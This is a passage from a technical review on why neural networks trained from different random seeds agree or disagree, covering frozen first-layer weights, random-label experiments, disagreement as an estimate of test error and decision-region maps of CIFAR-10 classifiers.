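| w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ | two examples on the axis | 1 | Yes |
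| w₁x₁ | two examples on the axis | 0 | No |
| (a + b)x₁ | two examples on the axis | 1 | No |
| w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ | the same, plus (1, 1) labelled +1 | 0 | No |
| (a + b)x₁ + w₂x₂ | the same, plus (1, 1) labelled +1 | 1 | No |

The seeds disagree only in the first row, where the data leave a direction of the plane unexplored and the rule has a parameter that responds to it. Sparse data alone don't cause disagreement, since the rule w₁x₁ gives the same answers from every seed although its training examples leave almost the whole plane empty. Spare parameters alone don't cause it either, as the last row shows. The third row has both, but the seeds still agree because its spare parameter has no effect on the function. Adding the single example (1, 1) forces w₂ to zero and removes the disagreement. The three points still leave most of the plane empty, but a linear rule only needs examples in every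 direction, not in every region.

Many different parameter settings give a neural network the same function. A ReLU unit outputs zero when its input is negative and passes a positive input on unchanged, so doubling its incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts one such free scaling factor for each hidden unit, along with the possible orderings of the units. A layer of ten units has ten free scaling factors and 3,628,800 possible orderings. According to the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), symmetries like these account for much of the high dimension of the solution sets in over-parameterised networks. The figure of 400,000 for MNIST counts parameter settings, so it overstates how freely the function can vary.

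Both kinds of redundancy appear in very small networks. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) trained ReLU networks with two hidden units on XOR, the task of detecting whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Gradient descent from random starts produced six distinct solutions in two families. The two families solve the task with different functions, so this redundancy is functional. In larger networks, the paper also found solutions that computed exactly the same function with almost uncorrelated internal representations.

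## Two-layer networks trained on data in a subspace

Like the linear classifier, a ReLU network trained on data in a subspace has first-layer weights that training never changes. Melamed and colleagues proved how these weights affect the decision boundary of a two-layer network. They were studying adversarial perturbations, which are small input changes chosen to make a classifier give a different answer, but their proofs also help predict how much two networks will differ.

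### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, had already worked out the geometry for linear classifiers. They tilted a boundary towards a direction in which the data do not vary, and showed that no data point changes class at any tilt below 90 degrees. If the data vary slightly in that direction, few points change class. In their example, the data have a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in another, and increasing the tilt from 9 to 81 degrees changes the class of 0.2% of the points. But a point that was 0.99 from the boundary may then be 0.16 from it, so a much smaller perturbation can push it across.

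The tilt need not depend on the seed. Tanay and Griffin experimented with linear support vector machines, which aim to separate the classes by a wide margin and have only one best set of weights for given data and settings. With a strong penalty on large weights, the boundary approached that of a classifier choosing the nearer class average. With a weak penalty, it tilted along low-variance directions to fit chance features of the training set. Two runs on the same data with the same settings would produce the same tilt, so boundary tilting supports step 2 of the argument, that different boundaries fit the data, but not step 3, that training produces different ones.

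### The network and its untrained weights

Melamed and colleagues study the network

N(x) = u₁σ(w₁·x) + … + uₘσ(wₘ·x),

where σ(z) = max(z, 0) is the ReLU function. Each of the m hidden neurons has a list of weights wᵢ, one for each of the d input numbers, and a single output weight uᵢ. The sign of N(x) gives the class. At the start, the entries of wᵢ are independent normal random numbers with mean zero and variance 1/d, and each uᵢ is +1/√m or −1/√m with equal probability. Gradient descent, in its full or stochastic form, then trains the wᵢ on the logistic loss. The uᵢ stay fixed.

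The training data lie exactly in a subspace P of dimension d − ℓ, so they do not vary in the ℓ directions orthogonal to P. The theorems assume nothing else about the number or arrangement of the training points.

The gradient for wᵢ is again a sum of multiples of the training inputs x for which the neuron is active, meaning that wᵢ·x is positive. The part of wᵢ in the unused directions, ŵᵢ, therefore keeps its initial value, as in the linear classifier. It also does not affect training, because it contributes nothing to the output for any training input. After training, the ŵᵢ are still random vectors, independent of each other and of everything the network has learned.

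He, Tsai and Ward (2022), in *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space*, had proved that these weights stay fixed in ReLU networks of any depth, even when training adjusts every layer. They also took a classifier that labelled 98.14% of MNIST test digits correctly and altered its first-layer weights along the direction in which MNIST images vary least. The output for an image of a 2 did not change, but the altered weights did affect the output once they moved the image in that direction.

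### A large gradient in the unused directions

Theorem 4.1 concerns any input x₀ in P, whether or not it was in the training set. Let k be the number of neurons active at x₀, let ∇N(x₀) be the gradient of the output with respect to the input, and let Π keep only the part of a vector in the unused directions. Then, with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16) over the initial weights,

‖Π∇N(x₀)‖ ≥ √(kℓ / (2md)).

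The proof starts from the gradient at x₀, which is the sum of uᵢwᵢ over the active neurons. Its part in the unused directions is the sum of uᵢŵᵢ. Which neurons are active depends only on the weights inside P, so this is a sum of k independent random vectors. Each entry of uᵢŵᵢ has variance 1/(md), so each entry of the sum has variance k/(md). The sum has ℓ entries, so its expected squared length is kℓ/(md). By a standard inequality for normal random variables, the squared length falls below half its expected value with probability at most e^(−ℓ/16). Taking the square root gives the theorem.

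Suppose half the neurons are active and 97% of the directions are unused. That would be the unused share for CIFAR-10 if its photographs lay exactly in the 98 directions that carry 90% of their variance. The lower bound is then 0.49, and the typical length is about 0.70. The bound depends on width only through the fraction k/m, so it is the same for 100 neurons as for 10,000. A wider network adds up more random vectors, but the output weights of ±1/√m shrink each one enough to compensate.

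Whether 0.49 is large depends on the size of the inputs and outputs. If pixel values are around 1, an image has length √d. Melamed and colleagues estimate that training effectively stops once the outputs for the hardest training points reach about log² d, because the gradient of the loss is then tiny. When d is very large, log² d is much smaller than √d, so a perturbation that is short compared with the image should be enough to reach the boundary. This argument doesn't apply at the size of a CIFAR-10 photograph, where log² d is about 64 and √d is about 55. Real outputs may be much lower than log² d, though. An output of 5 would fall to zero over a distance of about 7 if the gradient stayed at 0.70.

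### Perturbations that change the class

The gradient may not stay constant, because neurons switch on and off as the input moves. Theorem 5.1 gets around this by choosing a different direction. If the network predicts +1 at x₀, the input moves along

z = α (sum of ŵᵢ over neurons with uᵢ < 0, minus sum of ŵᵢ over neurons with uᵢ > 0),

where α is a positive number that sets the length. This raises the input to every neuron that counts towards −1 and raises none that count towards +1. For a prediction of −1, the opposite direction works. The theorem requires that

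ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1) log(m²d).

With probability at least 1 − 5(me^(−ℓ/16) + 1/√d), a suitable α then changes the predicted class, and the perturbation is no longer than

8√2 · |N(x₀)| · (m/k′) · √(d/ℓ),

where k′ is the number of active neurons whose output weights oppose the prediction. Apart from its sign, the direction does not depend on x₀, so one direction can mislead the network on any input in P.

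The theorem needs this condition because the neurons interfere with each other. A neuron's own untrained weights contribute about ℓ/d to the change in its input, and those of the other neurons add a random amount of about √(ℓm)/d. The neuron's own contribution is reliably larger only if ℓ is well above m. For d = 3,072 and ℓ = 3,000, the right-hand side of the condition is 2,730 with eight neurons and 3,181 with nine, so the theorem covers at most eight neurons.

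Even for eight neurons, the guarantee is weak. It holds with a probability of about 91%, and if two active neurons oppose the prediction, the perturbation's length may be up to 46 times the output. For an output of 1.2, that is as long as the image. Melamed and colleagues describe the condition as a technical limitation of their proof. For networks of realistic width, the gradient theorem is more useful than this guarantee.

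### From one network to two

Both theorems are about a single network, so the following claim about two networks is a short inference from the proof. If two networks start from independent seeds and train on the same data, their untrained weights remain independent of each other. Their gradients in the unused directions are then two independent random vectors. In 3,000 dimensions, such vectors are nearly always close to perpendicular, since the cosine of the angle between them has a standard deviation of only 0.018. The two boundaries should therefore tilt by similar amounts in unrelated directions.

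The networks should still mostly agree on images with random noise in the unused directions, and disagree on images that someone has altered to mislead one of them. With half the neurons active and d = 3,072, a step of length r in a random unused direction changes each network's output by roughly 0.013r if the same neurons stay active. A random step of length 55, as long as the image itself, changes the output by about 0.7, which is seldom enough to change the class if the output was 5. A step of length 7 against one network's gradient would lower that network's output by about 5 and hardly affect the other's.

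Two networks can have boundaries at the same distance from an image but in different places. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured ResNets' boundaries around 100 CIFAR-10 test images. They searched in successive perpendicular directions, and the boundary was only slightly farther away in later directions than in the first. Curvature was consistent across seeds, and the training method affected both distance and curvature much more than the architecture did. These results are compatible with the inference but do not test it, because the gradients of different networks in Melamed and colleagues' setting also have almost the same length, yet point in unrelated directions.

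### Smaller initial weights and L2 regularisation

If the untrained weights cause the tilt, shrinking them should reduce it. Theorem 6.1 gives an upper bound for initial weights with standard deviation β:

‖Π∇N(x₀)‖ ≤ β√(2kℓ/m),

again with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16). Dividing the initial weights by ten divides the bound by ten. With β = 1/(d√2), which for d = 3,072 is 78 times smaller than the standard value, the gradient in the unused directions is at most 1/√d, or 0.018.

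L2 regularisation (weight decay) has the same effect more gradually, because it multiplies every ŵᵢ by 1 − ηλ at each step, as in the linear classifier. With η = 0.02 and λ = 0.005, values from one of the paper's small experiments, shrinking the weights by a factor of 78 would take about 43,600 steps.

In the simplest experiment, Melamed and colleagues trained networks with 100 hidden neurons on seven points along a diagonal line in the plane. They trained both layers, a case the theorems don't cover. With default initial weights, the boundary passed close to the points, on either side of the line. Dividing the initial weights by three, or adding L2 regularisation, moved the boundary much farther away. Five-layer networks behaved similarly, and with either change their boundaries crossed the line almost at right angles.

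They also trained three-layer networks on MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions, and on random points from a 28-dimensional sphere placed in 784 dimensions. For 200 points in each case, they searched for a small perturbation that would change the class. The smaller the first layer's initial weights, the longer the perturbation had to be in the unused directions. The length needed inside the data subspace barely changed, which is consistent with the theory.

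The same remedies should also make two networks agree off the subspace. If both nearly ignore the unused directions, each network's output for an input is roughly its output for the nearest point in P, and any remaining disagreement comes from how they classify points in P. This is still a prediction, because the experiments measured how far the boundary was from the data and did not compare networks trained from different seeds.

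### Boundaries that cling to the data

In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) proposed a different reason why boundaries pass close to the data. They placed red and blue points on a flat sheet inside a cube and trained a network to separate them. The boundary lay almost flat against the sheet, with shallow dimples that put each cluster on its correct side, rather than forming a vertical wall between the colours. They describe a fast phase of training in which the boundary moves close to the data manifold, then a slower phase in which the dimples form. In a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell quickly in the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated.

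On this account, different networks have boundaries that nearly coincide with the manifold but can be quite different in parts of the input space without training or test images. Shamir and colleagues think networks develop large gradients perpendicular to the manifold because these make the data easier to fit. In Melamed and colleagues' setting, by contrast, training cannot change the first-layer weights in those directions, and the gradient is left over from the random initialisation.

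The position of the sheet explains part of the difference. In Shamir and colleagues' main illustration, the sheet is at a height of 0.5, so every input has 0.5 as its third coordinate. Training does change the weights on that coordinate, even though the coordinate never varies. The theorems require a subspace through the origin, where the corresponding coordinate is zero.

Shamir and colleagues note that a perturbation built on one network often works on another, and they list the reason as an open problem. This transfer is evidence that the untrained weights don't alone determine the boundary off the manifold, since perturbations would seldom transfer if they did. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* provides a second piece of evidence.

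A 2024 paper reports that adversarial perturbations mostly avoid the directions in which images vary most, as both accounts predict. But directions of intermediate variance individually contributed more to the perturbations than those of the lowest variance, where the weights should be closest to their initial values. So training has probably shaped much of the networks' sensitivity to small perturbations.

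### Real data and larger networks

Real data varies at least slightly in most directions. Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, therefore treat off-manifold directions as having low variance instead of none. They prove, for logistic regression and two-layer linear networks, that gradient descent learns slowly in these directions because its steps must be small enough for the directions of highest variance. In a linear model with squared loss and a step size of one over the largest variance, the weight along a direction with a ten-thousandth of that variance moves only about a tenth of the way from its initial value to its final one in 1,000 steps. The seed can therefore still affect the weights in low-variance directions after ordinary training, but its effect shrinks as training continues.

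Even when all the layers are trained, the first-layer weights stay frozen in the unused directions, as He and colleagues' result shows, but their effect on the output can change. The same calculation as in Theorem 4.1 gives a typical gradient of √(ℓ/d) times the norm of the vector of active neurons' output weights, so the gradient grows if training makes those weights larger. For deep linear networks, He and colleagues prove that training can either increase or reduce the sensitivity to unused directions, depending on the initial weights.

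The theorems do not carry over directly to the ResNets in the experiments above, because these are convolutional networks. Their first layer applies the same small filters at every position in an image, so the weights stay frozen only in directions orthogonal to every patch of every training image. A filter covering 3 by 3 pixels in three colours has 27 weights, and CIFAR-10 has about 50 million patches of that size. These patches almost certainly vary in all 27 directions, so no direction stays frozen.

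The result about width also depends on the scale of the output weights. Theorists sometimes use ±1/m instead of ±1/√m. With that scaling, the random contributions to the gradient in the unused directions would average out, and its typical size would shrink in proportion to 1/√m. With half the neurons active and 97% of directions unused, it would be 0.07 at 100 neurons and 0.007 at 10,000, so wider networks would agree more closely in those directions.

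In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) object that the effect disappears if training on the logistic loss continues indefinitely, as it did in the linear classifier. They attribute Melamed and colleagues' result to finite training and large initial weights, but accept that training is always finite in practice.

Their own theorem describes a vulnerability that remains in the limit. It assumes that the data form several low-dimensional clusters, each shifted by its own random offset. The network does learn weights along these offsets, and the more off-manifold directions there are, the smaller the perturbation needed to make it misclassify an input. This suggests that two networks would learn their off-manifold weights from the same offsets, so both could be vulnerable to small perturbations and still have boundaries that tilt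 in similar directions, which is nearly the opposite of the earlier inference.

### Curved manifolds

The central step of the proof can fail on a curved manifold. For example, the points of a circle around the origin span the whole plane, so no direction is perpendicular to all of them, and training can change every weight. Each point still has a direction perpendicular to the circle, but that direction is tangent to the circle a quarter of the way round.

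Melamed and colleagues pose as an open problem when a small perturbation at right angles to a curved manifold will change the class, and the problem appears to be still open. Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis (2025), in *Staying on the Manifold*, study curved manifolds, but with noise added to the training inputs. Noise that follows the surface improved accuracy on new data when the manifold was highly curved, but this result concerns inputs on the manifold and does not show where the decision boundary lies away from the manifold. Solving the open problem would not account for every adversarial example, since *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) cites earlier evidence that some lie on the manifold itself.

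## Networks trained on true labels and on random labels

A convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs probably has no frozen directions in its first layer. Whether copies trained from different seeds agree on new images therefore depends mostly on step 4 of the argument, which is whether the copies share a bias that leads them all to similar functions. One way to test this is to keep the network and the photographs but replace the labels with random ones. The data are then as sparse as before and the network has as many parameters, but the labels are unrelated to the pictures.

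### Fitting random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that ordinary image networks can fit random labels. They gave each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs a random class and trained a small Inception convolutional network with 1.65 million parameters on them. With the same training settings as for the true labels, the network fitted 100% of the random labels. Its accuracy on test photographs was 9.78%, about chance, compared with 85.75% for the same network trained on the true labels. A larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of random labels on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

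*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that this matters because a network that could represent only simple functions would have had a high training error on random labels. The result also makes step 2 concrete, since a network that can fit 60,000 arbitrary labels could fit all 50,000 training photographs correctly and give the 10,000 test photographs any labels at all. Networks trained on the true labels get most of the test photographs right, so something other than the number of parameters must be ruling out the other fits.

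### Twenty copies in three conditions

In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) compared copies of a network with each other, whereas Zhang and colleagues had measured accuracy without making that comparison. They trained 20 copies of a convolutional network in each of three conditions. The network has three convolutional layers, a hidden layer of 1,024 units and millions of weights. Within each condition, the copies differed only in their initial weights. Training stopped when the copies fitted the training set almost perfectly, or after 100 passes through it.

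| Condition | Training images | Training labels | Unseen images |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | CIFAR-10 photographs | Correct | CIFAR-10 test photographs |
| Random labels | The same photographs | One random set, the same for all 20 copies | The same test photographs |
| Random pixels | Random noise | CIFAR-10 labels, unrelated to the noise | New random noise |

Networks trained on the same random labels need not disagree about new images, even though there is nothing to learn. A rule that gives each new image the label of the most similar training image would fit the randomly labelled training set perfectly and score about 10% on the test set. Two copies of this rule would still agree on every new image, because both would look up the same label. Attri and Guth point out that networks would also agree if they memorised in this way and used the same measure of similarity.

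### Measuring disagreement between confident networks

Attri and Guth used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the measure from the ResNet-18 comparison at the beginning. It depends on entropy, which measures how widely a network spreads its probabilities over the classes. In the decibel units that they use,

H(p) = −10 Σₖ pₖ log₁₀ pₖ,

where pₖ is the probability of class k. Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and 10 when ten classes have equal shares. For M networks with probabilities p₁, …, p_M and average p̄, the divergence is

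JSD = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ).

The table applies this to two networks that must choose between "cat" and "dog".

| Network A (cat, dog) | Network B (cat, dog) | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 3.01 | 3.01 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 3.01 | 1.41 | 1.60 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 3.01 | 0 | 3.01 |

The average prediction is 50:50 in each of the last three rows, but the divergence is zero when both networks are unsure and high when they are confident of opposite answers. The maximum divergence for 20 networks and ten classes is 10. Twenty fully confident networks that each picked a class at random would have an average divergence of about 8.9, because some classes would be picked more often than others.

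For networks that fit a fixed dataset perfectly, *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) finds that this divergence reflects how much of the initial randomness survives training, as the spread between seeds did in the linear classifier. This makes the divergence the right quantity for testing step 4, but the paper argues against treating it as a measure of how much the data leave unknown, as researchers often do.

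### What the copies did

With true labels, the divergence stayed low on both training and test photographs. With random labels, the copies disagreed more while they were memorising, then came to agree almost completely on the training photographs. On test photographs, they grew more confident and disagreed more strongly, while their accuracy stayed near chance. Attri and Guth also report, without giving figures, that in further runs the predicted class on test photographs was uniformly distributed across initialisations. Two copies may therefore confidently label the same photograph differently, one as "frog" and the other as "truck".

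Copies trained on random pixels again agreed on the training images but diverged even more on new inputs. On new noise, their divergence was close to that of equally confident networks picking classes independently at random. The divergence between random-label copies stayed below that level, which may mean that they still shared a weak tendency. However, the comparison assumes that all networks are equally confident, and Attri and Guth do not present it as a statistical test.

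An earlier experiment supports the main result. In *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) trained groups of five networks on CIFAR-10, either with true labels or with one shared set of random labels. On test photographs, only the networks trained on true labels produced outputs similar to one another's.

### Why the labels make the difference

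The true-label and random-label copies have the same architecture and training photographs, and the test photographs are equally far from the training data in both conditions, so neither parameter count nor sparsity can explain the difference between the two conditions. If anything, the random-label copies have less spare capacity, because Attri and Guth found that random labels require wider networks as the training set grows.

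A likely explanation is that networks with different initial weights tend to learn the same features when those features help with many images. With true labels, a feature that responds to wheels reduces the error on thousands of photographs of cars and trucks, so gradient descent tends to strengthen it. With random labels, wheels don't indicate the class, so the network has to separate each photograph from similar ones using incidental details, and the initial weights can influence which details it uses.

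Two other studies fit this explanation. Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2023), in *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*, compared the features in the last hidden layers of 20 ResNet-18s. The more images a feature appeared in, the more networks had learned it. Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, found that networks learn the images of standard datasets in much the same order, whatever their seed. On a small set of mammal photographs with shuffled labels, the networks still memorised every label, but not in a common order.

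A regular relation between images and labels may not be enough to make networks agree, though. Hacohen and colleagues also trained 100 networks on artificial striped patches whose class depended on orientation and colour. The networks learned the task, but in different orders, and the usual pattern of agreement only partly returned by the end of training. Natural photographs may therefore have further structure that helps networks agree.

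Networks trained on random labels share an inductive bias, but it is not enough to determine the class of a new image. Morcos and colleagues found that the early layers of these networks were as similar to each other as those of networks trained on true labels. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) shows that the weights align with the principal components of the images even when the labels are random. Attri and Guth suggest that networks seem to use no inductive bias when they memorise arbitrary labels, which is probably too strong.

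The experiment was also limited to small networks and one dataset. Another limit is that training takes longer on random labels. By Attri and Guth's fitted curves, reaching 95% training accuracy on the full dataset takes about 36 passes with random labels and 12 with true ones. The test photographs also come from the same source as the training photographs, so agreement on them is little evidence of how the networks behave on inputs further away, such as the house numbers on which Zamyatin and colleagues' copies diverged. The random-pixel condition doesn't test this either, because those networks were trained on noise, and networks trained on photographs may treat noise differently.

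### Disagreement and test error

*Model Agreement via Anchoring* notes that some of the agreement under true labels follows from accuracy alone, but copies of a network agree more than their accuracy requires. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained 100 ResNet-18s from different initial weights on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. On average, a network mislabelled 33.7% of test photographs, and two networks disagreed on 30.7%. With that error rate, disagreement could be anywhere from zero to 67.4%. If the networks had erred independently and spread their errors evenly over the nine wrong classes, they would have disagreed on about 55%.

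Jiang and colleagues found that, across several datasets and many training settings, two copies of a network trained on the same data disagreed about as often as each made errors on test data. Researchers can therefore estimate a network's error without labelled test data by training a second copy and counting how often the two differ. Preetum Nakkiran and Yamini Bansal had reported the same pattern in 2020 for networks trained on separate datasets. It is more surprising for copies trained on the same data, because one might expect them to agree much more often.

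The explanation that Jiang and colleagues offer depends on calibration. For each image, take the share of all copies that predict each class. The copies are calibrated as a group if, among images that a share q of them label "cat", a share q really are cats. Suppose the only classes are cats and dogs, and consider the images that 80% of copies label "cat". Two randomly chosen copies disagree on such an image with probability

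0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32.

If the copies are calibrated, 80% of these images are cats, which 20% of copies get wrong, and 20% are dogs, which 80% of copies get wrong. The average error is therefore 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 32%, the same as the disagreement. Both equal 2q(1 − q) for any q, so they are also equal over the whole test set. If only 60% of these images were cats, the disagreement would still be 32%, but the error would be 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8, or 44%.

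Jiang and colleagues extend the proof to any number of classes and show that the gap between disagreement and error can't exceed a measure of the calibration error. For the 100 ResNet-18s, the gap was 3 percentage points and the limit was about 10.

Random-label networks can also satisfy the equality between disagreement and test error. If the copies' predictions for each test photograph are split evenly among ten classes, two copies disagree 90% of the time, and each is wrong 90% of the time. A rule that gives each test photograph the label of the most similar training image breaks the equality, because it has the same 90% error but no disagreement. Fitting the training data therefore does not guarantee calibration, and Jiang and colleagues do not prove why their networks are calibrated.

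### Where the equality fails

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the method is circular, because checking calibration on new data requires the labels the method was supposed to make unnecessary. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this. Kirsch and Gal also tested 25 wide ResNets and found that calibration worsened as disagreement rose, even on CIFAR-10's own test set. It was worse still on CINIC-10, which adds photographs of the same classes from ImageNet. Test error still rose almost linearly with disagreement, so the relation seems more robust than the calibration argument can explain.

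The equality between disagreement and test error also depends on how training ends. Johnson and Zhang (2023), in *Inconsistency, Instability, and Generalization Gap of Deep Neural Network Training*, included networks that had not fitted every training example. Disagreement was close to test error on one of their three datasets and less close on the other two.

Jiang, Baek and Kolter deliberately broke the equality between the networks' error rate and their rate of disagreement. They theorise that it depends on the balance between common and rare features in the data, so they sorted CIFAR-10 photographs by how blue they were and divided them into five groups. In one group, the networks were wrong on 41% of images but disagreed with each other on only 31%. Merging classes, which should have little effect under their theory, left the gap at about 4 or 5 points.

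The networks in that group agreed on many wrong answers, as different language models do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance, and more accurate models shared more of their errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

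## Decision regions of CIFAR-10 classifiers across seeds, architectures and widths

Two networks can agree on nearly every test photograph and still have different boundaries between them. *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* (Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues, 2022) compares networks' boundaries more directly by mapping flat slices of image space for several kinds of CIFAR-10 classifier.

### Mapping a slice of image space

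Three photographs x₁, x₂ and x₃ determine a plane, and every point on it is an image of the form

x₁ + a(x₂ − x₁) + b(x₃ − x₁).

If a and b are both zero, this is the first photograph. If both are one third, it is an equal blend of all three. Somepalli and colleagues chose three training photographs at random and laid a grid over a rectangle containing the triangle between them and some space around it. They ran a network on every grid point and coloured the point by the predicted class. The coloured patches are cross-sections of the network's decision regions. (Two patches of the same colour may belong to one region, because they can be connected through the other 3,070 dimensions.)

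To compare two networks, they computed a reproducibility score, which is the share of grid points that both networks put in the same class, averaged over 500 planes with 2,500 points each. This is one minus the disagreement. For example, suppose a plane passes through an aeroplane (A), a bird (B) and a frog (F), and two networks classify 12 points on it:

| Row | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
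| Top | A A F F | A A A F |
| Middle | A A F F | A A F F |
| Bottom | A B B F | B B B F |

The networks differ at the third point of the top row and the first point of the bottom row, so they agree on 10 of 12 points, or 83.3%. If they agree on 9 of 12 points in a second plane, their score over both planes is 79.2%.

These planes stay fairly close to the data. The average distance between CIFAR-10 training photographs is 4,838, and a triangle with sides of that length has its centre about 2,800 from each corner. The planes also run mostly along the 98 directions that account for 90% of the variance. The score therefore gives little information about the low-variance directions, where the theory for two-layer networks predicts the largest effect of the seed. It also doesn't show what happens much farther from the data, where Somepalli and colleagues found that the maps look quite different.

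### Scores between seeds

The table gives the agreement between copies of the same network trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with different seeds. ResNet-18, WideResNet and VGG are convolutional networks. The vision transformer (ViT) and the MLP-Mixer both cut an image into small patches, which the ViT combines through attention and the MLP-Mixer through fully connected layers. The figures for test photographs come from the supplement to *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, which also covers 100,000 copies of those photographs altered by, for example, rotation, cropping, blur or shifted colours.

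| Network | Test accuracy | Agreement on test photographs | Agreement on altered photographs | Agreement on planes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28x30 | – | 96.24% | 84.79% | 86.61% |
| ResNet-18 | 95.30% | 95.96% | 84.02% | 83.74% |
| VGG-19 | 93.13% | – | – | 80.92% |
| ViT | 75.49% | 86.94% | 78.44% | 75.13% |
| MLP-Mixer | 82.04% | 82.55% | 69.89% | 66.51% |

Two ResNet-18s trained from different seeds disagree on about 4% of test photographs and 16% of points on the planes. They disagree as often on altered photographs as on the planes, even though a person would still recognise many of those photographs easily. The seed therefore matters more away from the test distribution, but the two networks still agree on most inputs there.

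The optimiser also affects the scores. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for weights at which the training error stays low even after a small change to the weights. Adding it to SGD raised the score from 83.74% to 87.22% for ResNet-18 and from 80.92% to 84.21% for VGG, but by only 1.6 points for the MLP-Mixer and 0.06 for the ViT. Somepalli and colleagues also conclude that SGD gives more reproducible boundaries than Adam. Their figures support this for ResNet-18 and the ViT, but VGG and the MLP-Mixer scored slightly higher with Adam.

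Distillation trains a "student" network to reproduce the outputs of a trained "teacher". For almost every pair of architectures, the student's decision regions were more similar to the teacher's than were those of a network with the same architecture and initial weights trained on the ordinary labels. The teacher's outputs carry more information than the labels, such as how much a particular cat resembles a dog. Matching these outputs on the training images also made the two networks' decision regions more similar between those images.

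Extra data between the photographs had a less consistent effect. Mixup trains a network on blends of two photographs, with the labels blended in the same proportions, which adds training examples along the edges of the triangles. A ResNet-18 trained with mixup and one trained without it gave the same class to 77.4% of points, compared with 83.74% for two seeds without mixup. For the ViT, agreement between training with and without mixup was 80.8%, higher than the 75.13% between seeds. Somepalli and colleagues regard the change as slight.

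### How much accuracy explains

Some of the agreement on test photographs follows from accuracy alone. At the accuracies in the table, two ResNet-18s must agree on at least 90.6% of the photographs, two MLP-Mixers on at least 64.1% and two ViTs on at least 51.0%. Accuracy guarantees no minimum agreement on the planes, because a blend of a frog and an aeroplane has no correct label.

Accuracy can't be the whole explanation, though, because the ViT is 6.6 points less accurate than the MLP-Mixer and still agrees with its copies more often on all three kinds of input. Two ViTs agree on 86.94% of test photographs but can both be right on at most 75.49%, so they must give the same wrong answer on at least 11%, which is nearly half of each network's errors. The ViT is also an exception to the rule that two copies disagree about as often as each makes errors. ResNet-18 has 4.0% disagreement and 4.7%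 error, and the MLP-Mixer has 17.5% and 18.0%, but the ViT has 13.1% and 24.5%. This ViT has only six layers and no pretraining, which may be why its copies share so many errors across seeds.

The results for SAM likewise suggest that agreement can change without much change in accuracy. SAM raised ResNet-18's accuracy by only 0.4 points but its agreement score by 3.5.

In *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary*, Lei, He and colleagues (2022) nevertheless found a clear overall relation between higher test accuracy and lower disagreement. They trained three convolutional architectures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, using ten seeds for each setting. They measured disagreement on 100,000 artificial images per dataset, made by a generator trained for the purpose. Longer training and more training data reduced both error and disagreement, and wrong labels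 in the training data increased disagreement. A common cause could explain much of this, since data that determine the right answer more fully should make networks both more accurate and more alike.

Adversarial training trains a network partly on inputs built to mislead it. In Lei and colleagues' experiments, it lowered accuracy and raised disagreement. Paiton and colleagues found that it moves boundaries farther from test photographs and makes them flatter, so a flatter boundary is not necessarily more reproducible.

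### Differences between architectures

Changing the architecture can alter the regions more than changing the seed. In one plane through images of an aeroplane, a frog and a bird, Somepalli and colleagues found that the ViT and the MLP-Mixer consistently produced an "automobile" region, which the convolutional networks did not. Fully connected networks produced more complicated and broken-up regions than any other family. The convolutional networks' regions closely resembled one another, with or without skip connections, which carry a layer's input past later layers. These regions differed substantially from those of the ViT, the MLP-Mixer and the fully connected network, which also differed from one another.

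This is expected if the architecture determines much of the implicit bias. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in the image, so it tends to treat a wheel in one corner much like a wheel in another. A fully connected network has to learn this from examples. Both can fit the training photographs, but they tend to classify the images that lie between those photographs differently.

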